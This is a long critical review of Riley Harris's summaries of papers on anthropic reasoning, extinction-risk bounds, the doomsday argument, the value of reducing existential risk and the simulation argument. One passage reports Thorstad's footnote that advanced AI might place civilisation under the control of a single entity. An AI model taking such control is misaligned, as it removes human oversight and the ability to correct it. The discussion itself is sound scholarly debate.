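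Trammell replies that this is an effect of the doomsday argument, which treats an early place in history as evidence that history will be short. The numbers support him. With very many planets, SSA gives the higher risk a probability of about 56% in the first year. Surviving that year multiplies the odds by 5/9, the ratio of the two chances of surviving a year, which lowers the probability to 41%. Under SIA the odds start at even and change by the same factor, so the result is 36%. With only one planet, SSA starts at about 58% and falls further, to 36%. This is because anyone who reaches the second year knows that history has lasted as long as it can, so the doomsday argument no longer applies. With very many planets this extra fall disappears, but survival is still ordinary evidence against the higher risk.

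The anthropic shadow can return in full if the reference class is narrow enough. Suppose there are very many planets, and people compare themselves only with observers at the same stage of their planet's history. Some planets will reach the second year whichever risk is correct, and everyone in the reference class lives on one of them. Being in the second year is then no evidence about the risk, so the probability stays at 50%.

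Crisford finds this choice of reference class arbitrary. "The same stage" could mean 4.5 billion years after a planet forms, 3.7 billion years after life begins or 100,000 years after language appears. He also notes that Bostrom, in *Anthropic Bias*, trusts anthropic conclusions only if they hold for a reasonable range of reference classes. By that standard, Bostrom should not rely on the anthropic shadow.

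### Turchin's defence

Two years before Thomas's paper, Turchin (2022) defended a weaker form of the shadow in *A Pin and a Balloon*. He accepts that SIA is a strong argument against extreme versions, such as a vacuum collapse every 10,000 years, but he thinks that most inhabited planets may still have survived by luck. If 10,000 planets each have a 1% chance of surviving and another 10 are certain to survive, about 100 of the dangerous planets will remain alongside the 10 safe ones, so most observers will live on planets that survived by luck.

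The arithmetic is correct, but the result comes from the initial ratio. Dangerous planets outnumber safe ones by 1,000 to 1 at first and by only 10 to 1 afterwards, so survival still shifts the odds towards safety by a factor of 100. Someone with good reason to believe the initial ratio should expect a high risk, and Thomas's method gives the same answer. The example doesn't justify a further correction for histories that nobody could observe.

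Turchin also limits the reference class to people who can understand the anthropic shadow, who he says have existed for only about 50 years. This is another narrow choice of the kind Crisford objects to.

Turchin's main concern is what he calls anthropic fragility. If Earth has survived by luck, a catastrophe may be long overdue, and a small human action could set it off. His main example is runaway global warming. The argument assumes a strong anthropic shadow, so it is unconvincing if Thomas is right. But a simpler reason for caution, which doesn't depend on the shadow, is that a climate that has remained stable through slow natural changes may not withstand a much faster change caused by people.

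### Bounds on natural extinction

If Thomas is right, scientists don't need to raise their estimates of natural hazards to allow for histories that left no survivors. They still have to account for eroded craters, uncertain dates and small numbers of events. Earth's long exposure to cosmic rays would also be useful evidence about collider safety again.

Tegmark and Bostrom tried to avoid the supposed bias by using the date when Earth formed. If vacuum collapses were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, and Earth formed quite late. They concluded with 95% confidence that the average time between collapses is at least 2.5 billion years. Thomas argues that we can also use as evidence that no collapse has happened here since the Big Bang, which raises that minimum to 4.5 billion years.

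Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, apply similar reasoning to all natural risks together, including unknown ones. They assume a constant extinction rate μ, so the chance of surviving for t years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the risk were 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million, and if it were 1 in 87,000, about 10%. They conclude that the annual risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about 2 million years ago, lowers the second figure to 1 in 870,000. Thomas notes that these likelihoods are not a complete Bayesian analysis, and that someone with strong independent reasons to expect a higher rate might still believe the rate is higher.

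Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also test whether selection could have biased their result. Humans had to survive long enough to become capable of studying their past, so they may have been bound to find a long history. In the paper's simplest model, this ability appears by chance at a constant rate. However low that rate is, the bounds on the extinction rate change by less than a factor of two. If extinction were very likely, the few humans who became able to study their past before dying out would have done so unusually early, and would find a short history.

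The bias becomes severe only if early science is almost impossible. If humans always needed 195,000 years to develop it, for example, a history of 200,000 years would be weak evidence about the extinction rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible, partly because people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. They also check the bounds against the fossil record, in which *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and mass extinctions happened about once every 30 million years.

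Thomas thinks the correction is unnecessary even if science always takes a fixed time to develop, because lasting long enough to become scientists is evidence of a low extinction rate. Once the formula includes this evidence, it gives the same bounds as before the correction. Thomas therefore disagrees with Snyder-Beattie and colleagues about the method, but neither side thinks selection seriously weakens the bounds.

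### New technology and advanced AI

The bounds apply only to risks that have stayed the same or fallen over human history. Risks from new technology can easily exceed them. If one nuclear war in 1,000 caused human extinction, Kennedy's estimate of the odds of war during the Cuban Missile Crisis would imply an extinction risk in 1962 more than four times the bound of 1 in 14,000. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also mention biotechnology and artificial general intelligence as possible future dangers.

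Our long history of surviving volcanoes is no evidence about the risk from advanced AI, because our ancestors were never exposed to it. Advanced AI systems also haven't existed long enough for our survival alongside them to be much evidence. Even if AI carried a 1% risk of extinction each year, we would have about a 90% chance of surviving ten years, so a safe decade would barely distinguish that risk from none. Later systems may also be able to do things that earlier ones couldn't, so surviving several years with weaker systems doesn't repeatedly test the same risk. These reasons explain why past survival offers little reassurance about AI, without appealing to the anthropic shadow.

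In *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics*, the blogger Anatoly Karlin, posting as akarlin (2025), tries to use the shadow to predict the future of AI. He starts from a version of SSA that treats each moment of experience as a random draw from all such moments. Worlds that survive advanced AI could contain vastly more of them than worlds that don't, including memories and simulations of our own time. He infers that we probably live in a world that survives, so if advanced AI is close, dangerous and hard to control, something will probably delay it. His main candidates are a war between the United States and China over Taiwan, which makes most of the most advanced chips, and a bioterrorist attack linked to AI that turns the world against the technology.

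Karlin also gives non-anthropic reasons to expect a war, including China's military build-up and competition over AI. When he wrote, a forecasting site put the chance of a US–China war before 2035 at 13%. His anthropic argument would raise the probability further just because many people might live afterwards. Thomas's paper is about past records and doesn't discuss this, but his advice to match credences to chances doesn't support such an increase.

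A commenter called Ape in the coat compared Karlin's argument to a belief that God protects civilisation from extinction, restated in technical language. Turchin, who is more sympathetic to anthropic arguments, objected that a war which delayed AI by five years would not be enough even on Karlin's assumptions. Far more observers would have to live during the delay than had lived before the war, which Turchin thought would take about 1,000 years at roughly today's level of civilisation.

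## What Harris's summaries say about doomsday, high risk and simulations

Like Karlin's argument about AI, the doomsday argument reasons from our place among observers, but it predicts an early end to humanity. The physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie based it on birth rank, a person's place in the order of all human births. *Doomsday rings twice* (Mogensen 2019) bases it on our importance instead. If we live at the one time when humanity can either destroy itself or make itself safe, we are among the most important people who will ever live. That would be much more surprising in a long history than in a short one, so our importance seems to be evidence that history will be short.

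### From 5% to 98%

Mogensen measures people's importance by the largest expected difference, good or bad, that they could make to the value of human history. Someone who could have lowered the risk of extinction but did nothing is therefore still important.

Harris leaves out this definition but keeps the paper's numbers. If humanity dies out soon, 100 billion people will ever have lived, compared with 100 trillion if it survives. In both cases, we are among the 10 billion most important people.

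Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), which treats us as drawn at random from all observers, the chance of being in that group is 10% in the short history and 0.01% in the long one. We are therefore 1,000 times as likely to be in it if extinction is near. This raises a 5% credence in near-term extinction, or odds of 1 to 19, to odds of 1,000 to 19, or 98%.

Harris uses footnotes to check how much the result depends on these numbers. The size of the important group makes no difference. If it were 1 billion, the chances would be 1% and 0.001%, which is still a ratio of 1,000 to 1. The number of people in the short history matters slightly. With 200 billion people, the factor falls to 500 and the final credence to 96%. The footnote with this second calculation is the one that has "million" instead of "billion".

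### Why Mogensen rejects the older argument

The Carter–Leslie argument also gives 98%. The chance of being, say, the 60 billionth person is 1 in 100 billion in the short history and 1 in 100 trillion in the long one, so the evidence again favours the short history by a factor of 1,000. The self-indication assumption (SIA) cancels this, because it favours the longer history by 1,000 to 1 from the start. Harris explains this and says that importance is additional evidence. He doesn't explain why Mogensen thinks SIA can't cancel the evidence from importance too, although this takes up much of the paper.

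Mogensen starts with a well-known objection to SIA. Suppose two physical theories fit the data equally well, but one implies a trillion times as many observers. SIA seems to let a philosopher tell physicists, without an experiment, that this theory is almost certainly true. Mogensen replies that the philosopher also knows she is "here now", at a place and time that exactly one observer occupies on either theory. Under SSA, she is a trillion times as likely to be that observer if the theory with fewer observers is true, which cancels the advantage SIA gives the other theory.

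We also know that we are here now, which cancels the advantage that SIA gives to a long future and implies that we were born before anyone who will exist only if humanity survives. Mogensen concludes that learning our exact birth rank adds nothing. Similarly, if we already know that a witness reported a mugger wearing a blue jumper, learning that the witness reported either a blue jumper or a green elephant adds nothing.

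But "I am here now" doesn't imply that I am important. Mogensen therefore counts importance as new evidence, which SIA can't cancel because it has already cancelled the evidence from location:

| Step | Effect on the odds of extinction | New odds | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| SIA | Divide by 1,000 | 1 to 19,000 | 0.005% |
| "I am here now" | Multiply by 1,000 | 1 to 19 | 5% |
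| Birth rank | None | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| Importance | Multiply by 1,000 | 1,000 to 19 | 98% |

### Early people and influence

The last step is a mistake because Bayes factors multiply this way only when the pieces of evidence are independent, and importance isn't independent of being early. On Mogensen's assumptions, all 10 billion important people are among the first 100 billion, whether or not humanity survives. Someone who knows that she is among the first 100 billion therefore has a 10% chance of being important on either hypothesis, so learning that she is important leaves her credence in extinction at 5%.

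This supports a natural objection to the argument, that early people have more influence because more of history comes after them. If so, their influence is no further evidence about how long history will last. Mogensen argues that people in earlier centuries couldn't predict their effects on the distant future, so only people in our time are this important. That makes importance rarer among early people, but equally rare on both hypotheses.

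Mogensen accepts that a more detailed description of our place in history could make importance redundant as evidence, but he thinks "here now" is too uninformative to do this. By his own account, though, we can infer from "here now" that we are among the first 100 billion people, which is enough for the calculation.

Importance could still be evidence if it were more common among early people under one hypothesis than under the other. For example, if humanity is more likely to survive when people have real power over the risks, importance would be evidence of survival. Someone who accepts SSA and rejects SIA still reaches 98%, but from birth rank alone.

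### Whether we are powerless

Mogensen also considers whether we could avoid his conclusion by thinking of ourselves as less unusual. The risk of extinction might never fall, but at 15% a century, humanity would have less than a 50% chance of lasting 450 years and less than a 1% chance of lasting 3,000. Or the risk might fall and then rise again when the stars burn out, so that today's level is about average. But far fewer future lives would be at stake by then, so people today would still be unusually important.

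This leaves the possibility that we can't affect the risk. Mogensen compares us to a herd of triceratops watching the asteroid fall. He leans towards this answer, but isn't sure whether it would make work to prevent extinction a low priority.

Harris reports this preference correctly but confuses danger with importance. He writes that if the risk is high because we can't affect it, "we are not living at a time of unique risk". Mogensen argues that we could be powerless even at a uniquely dangerous time. If importance adds nothing to what we know from being early, it gives us no reason to accept either conclusion.

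### What reducing the risk is worth

Mogensen's argument is about whether we can change the risk of extinction, while Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* is about how valuable it would be to do so. Many people believe both that existential risk is high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable. Thorstad argues that the first belief weakens the case for the second.

He begins with a model from Toby Ord in which every century has the same value v and the same risk of extinction r. A century counts only if humanity survives it, so the expected value of the future is

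v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If humanity survives this century, it gains v and then has the same expected future again. Survival is therefore worth v + v(1 − r)/r, which equals v/r. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by f × r, so the gain is

f × r × v/r = f × v

Halving this century's risk adds the same value whether r is high or low. If r is 20%, survival is worth 5v, and halving the risk raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points. That adds 0.5v, taking the value of the future from 4v to 4.5v. If r is 2%, survival is worth 50v, but halving the risk raises the chance of survival by only one percentage point, so the gain is again 0.5v. Even removing all of this century's risk would add only v.

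Harris explains this without formulas. In his replies to comments on the summary, he helped a reader who expected a cut from 20% to 10% to be worth ten times as much as a cut from 2% to 1%. He doesn't compare equal cuts in percentage points, which are worth less to people who think the risk is high. Taking one point off a 20% risk adds 0.05v, compared with 0.5v for a 2% risk.

The gains are larger if later centuries are more valuable, and how much larger depends heavily on how fast value grows. Harris reports that, with a 20% risk, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 0.5v if value grows in proportion to time and 4.5v if it grows with the square of time. Thorstad's appendix also considers growth with the cube of time, which might happen if humanity settled space in every direction. The same cut would then be worth 60.5v.

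### Removing the risk for good

An action might instead cut the risk by a fraction f in every century. The gain is then (v/r) × f/(1 − f). With a 20% risk per century, a 10% cut adds about 0.56v, a 50% cut adds 5v and a 90% cut adds 45v. As the cut approaches 100%, the gain grows without limit, because with no risk humanity would last forever and every century would add v.

Harris called this result the "repugnant solution" in an EA Forum post more than a year before his summary appeared (rileyharris, 2022, *rileyharris's Quick takes*). Permanently removing even a tiny risk would be infinitely valuable, even if each century were barely worth having. He added that any action with a tiny chance of achieving this might be infinitely valuable too, and then "everything breaks".

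The infinity comes from assuming that history could go on forever. If humanity could last at most a billion years (10 million centuries), permanent safety would be worth at most 10 million v, and a one-in-a-billion chance of it would be worth at most 0.01v. Thorstad also notes that we can reach only a finite amount of space, and says he knows of no proposal that would remove all existential risk forever.

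### The time of perils

Reducing the risk can be very valuable if it is high only for a short time. Suppose the risk is r for N centuries, including this one, and then falls permanently to a lower level s. Once humanity is safe, its future is worth v(1 − s)/s. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f then adds

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s

The first part is the gain during the dangerous period and is always less than v. The second is the extra chance of reaching safety, multiplied by the value of a safe future.

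For example, suppose the risk is 20% for two centuries and 0.1% afterwards. A 10% cut raises the chance of surviving this century by 2 percentage points. Humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the next century, so the chance of reaching safety rises by 1.6 points. A safe future is worth 999v, so the gain is about 16v. Thorstad's text says 160 centuries here, but his formula and table both give 16. The table shows the value of the same 10% cut in other cases:

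| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

Harris describes the time of perils as lasting less than 50 centuries, with a later risk below 1%. These limits are too loose, because Thorstad mentions them as the points at which a very high value becomes hard to defend, and a period well within them may still give a low value. Harris also says the hypothesis combines all the earlier changes to the model, including growth in value. Larks, a forum member, objected that it is a different model. Larks was right, because Thorstad's formula keeps value constant and the action affects only this century's risk.

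Thorstad considers three reasons to expect a large fall in risk. The first is that humanity may become wiser and more united. But several countries each contain at least 5% of the world's population, so if they acted for everyone, they would be acting for at most 20 times as many people. The second is Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, in which richer societies spend more on safety. Thorstad thinks this is among the best arguments, but it treats consumption as the source of risk, while the greatest dangers probably come from new technology. The third is that people may settle other planets. This would protect against asteroids, but Ord estimates natural risk at only 1 in 10,000 this century, compared with 1 in 6 for all existential risk.

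Harris covers all three, but says Thorstad concludes that we probably don't live in a time of perils. Thorstad makes a weaker claim in the paper, that the arguments for the time of perils hypothesis are inconclusive.

Harris also doesn't mention that Thorstad sets aside an important argument about AI. In a footnote, Thorstad says advanced AI might end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity that could manage existential risks. He thinks the question is too large for the paper. Larks, a forum member, thought this argument was the main reason most people believe in a time of perils. Another member, titotal, defended leaving it out but eventually agreed that it deserved more than a footnote.

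### Uncertainty about future risk

The forum post *Extinction risk and longtermism* objects that we don't know the long-run risk. Some dangers, such as the arrival of superintelligent AI, may threaten humanity only once, and others may turn out not to exist. Uncertainty about the annual risk also makes a long future more likely than it would be if the risk were known to equal the average. If the annual risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.01%, humanity has about an 18% chance of surviving 10,000 years. If the risk were known to be 0.055%, the average of the two, the chance would be 0.4%.

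The post suggests a 5% or 10% probability that something will secure humanity's long-term survival, which it describes as a subjective judgement. Even a probability this low could greatly increase the value of reducing risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk per century is 20% for two centuries and 0.01% afterwards, and a 90% chance that it stays at 20% forever. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 16v, compared with 0.1v if the risk is certain to stay at 20%.

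In the discussion of Harris's summary, forum member Wei Dai asked what could keep the risk at 10% a century forever. Wei Dai argued that once civilisation had developed all possible technology, it could build defences against every known danger without worrying about new ones. Wei Dai put the chance that some threat has no workable defence at perhaps 20%.

In a forum reply, Thorstad accepts that even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong time of perils makes reducing risk astronomically valuable under many assumptions. The result depends on which assumptions are used. If two dangerous centuries were followed by a risk of 1 in 10 million per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth about 160,000v. A one-in-a-million chance of that scenario adds only 0.16v, unless later centuries are much more valuable than ours. Thorstad therefore gives a good reason not to infer an astronomical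 value from high risk alone, but he doesn't show that the value is small.

### Whether we live in a simulation

If we live in a simulation, whoever runs it might switch it off. Thomas (2024), in *Simulation Expectation*, mentions this danger as a practical reason to consider whether we are simulated, though he calls such reasoning highly speculative. Harris leaves the danger out and concentrates on the argument that we are probably simulated.

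Nick Bostrom argued that we are probably simulated if simulated people greatly outnumber everyone else. But he gives that condition a probability of only about one third, which leaves a two-thirds chance that we are not simulated. Evidence for the condition is also hard to find, because we might learn little from a simulated world about the world outside it.

Thomas avoids this problem by first supposing that we are not simulated. Harris sets out the argument as three premises:

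1. If we are not simulated, the expected ratio of simulated to non-simulated people in worlds like ours is very high.
2. The fact that we live in such a world includes almost all our relevant evidence.
3. If both of these are true, we are very probably simulated.

The first premise can be true even if simulations are unlikely. Bostrom estimated that a computer the size of a planet could simulate all human mental history in one second, using less than a millionth of its computing power. If there is a 1% chance that our descendants will run a million simulations of our century, each with as many people as the original, the expected ratio of simulated to original people is 10,000.

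Harris reports Thomas's proof that the expected ratio is a lower bound on the odds that we are simulated, but doesn't show how it works. In Thomas's example, if we are not simulated, there is a 90% chance that no simulated people live in worlds like ours and a 10% chance that there are 100 for every non-simulated person. The expected ratio is therefore 10. The possibilities compare as follows:

| Possibility | Relative probability |
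|---|---|
| We are not simulated, and there are no simulations | 9 |
| We are not simulated, and there are simulations | 1 |
| We are simulated | At least 100 |

The odds that we are simulated are at least 100 to 10, a probability of at least 91%. The probability could be higher, because we might be in a simulation made by people whose world is nothing like ours.

The result depends heavily on first assuming that we are not simulated. If 10% were instead our overall credence that such simulations exist, the chance that we are in one would be just under 10%. Assuming that we are not simulated would then lower our credence that they exist to about 0.1%, and the expected ratio would be only 0.11.

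Thomas thinks we can make the supposition first because our knowledge of computers and people would then apply to the real world. But starting with an overall credence of 10% and applying SIA would also give odds of 10 to 1, because a world with simulations contains 101 times as many people. Anyone who rejects SIA should therefore look closely at the first premise.

### Defining "Earthy" worlds

Harris calls the worlds in Thomas's reference class "Earthy", meaning minor variants of 21st-century Earth, though Thomas doesn't use the word. Harris also explains reference classes with the smoker example, while the working paper Harris summarised, Thomas's *Simulation expectation* (2021), uses patients' blood types. In the published version, Thomas uses the smoker example and thanks Harris for helpful discussions, but it is unclear who first thought of the example.

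It is hard to decide what "Earthy" should include. Our universe seems to be more than 10 billion years old and mostly lifeless, but someone making a simulation would probably create only the inhabited part and make the rest appear to exist. If an Earthy world must really be old and mostly lifeless, few simulations will qualify, and the first premise may fail. If the definition drops that requirement, it leaves out evidence that we are not simulated, and the second premise may fail.

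One possible solution Harris gives is to require only that the world *appears* old and mostly lifeless, but he says this raises complicated issues. The main one is whether our evidence consists only of appearances. Thomas would prefer to say that it can include facts about the world, such as the age of the universe. He suggests that we might not be able to know such facts if appearances alone make it very likely that we are simulated, but admits he has no compelling argument for this.

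The argument may still work if the definition leaves out some evidence. Thomas shows in the working paper that the lower bound falls in proportion to the strength of the missing evidence. For example, if the expected ratio is 10,000 and the missing evidence is 100 times as probable for non-simulated people, the odds that we are simulated are still at least 100 to 1.

Harris also reports that Thomas disagrees with Bostrom and the philosopher Preston Greene, who think that finding a laboratory running billions of simulations should make us more confident that we are simulated. Thomas argues that most simulations probably don't contain simulations of their own. If the real world ran 100 simulations and each of those ran another 100, 99% of all worlds would contain no simulations. Finding that our world contains simulations could therefore be evidence that we are not simulated.
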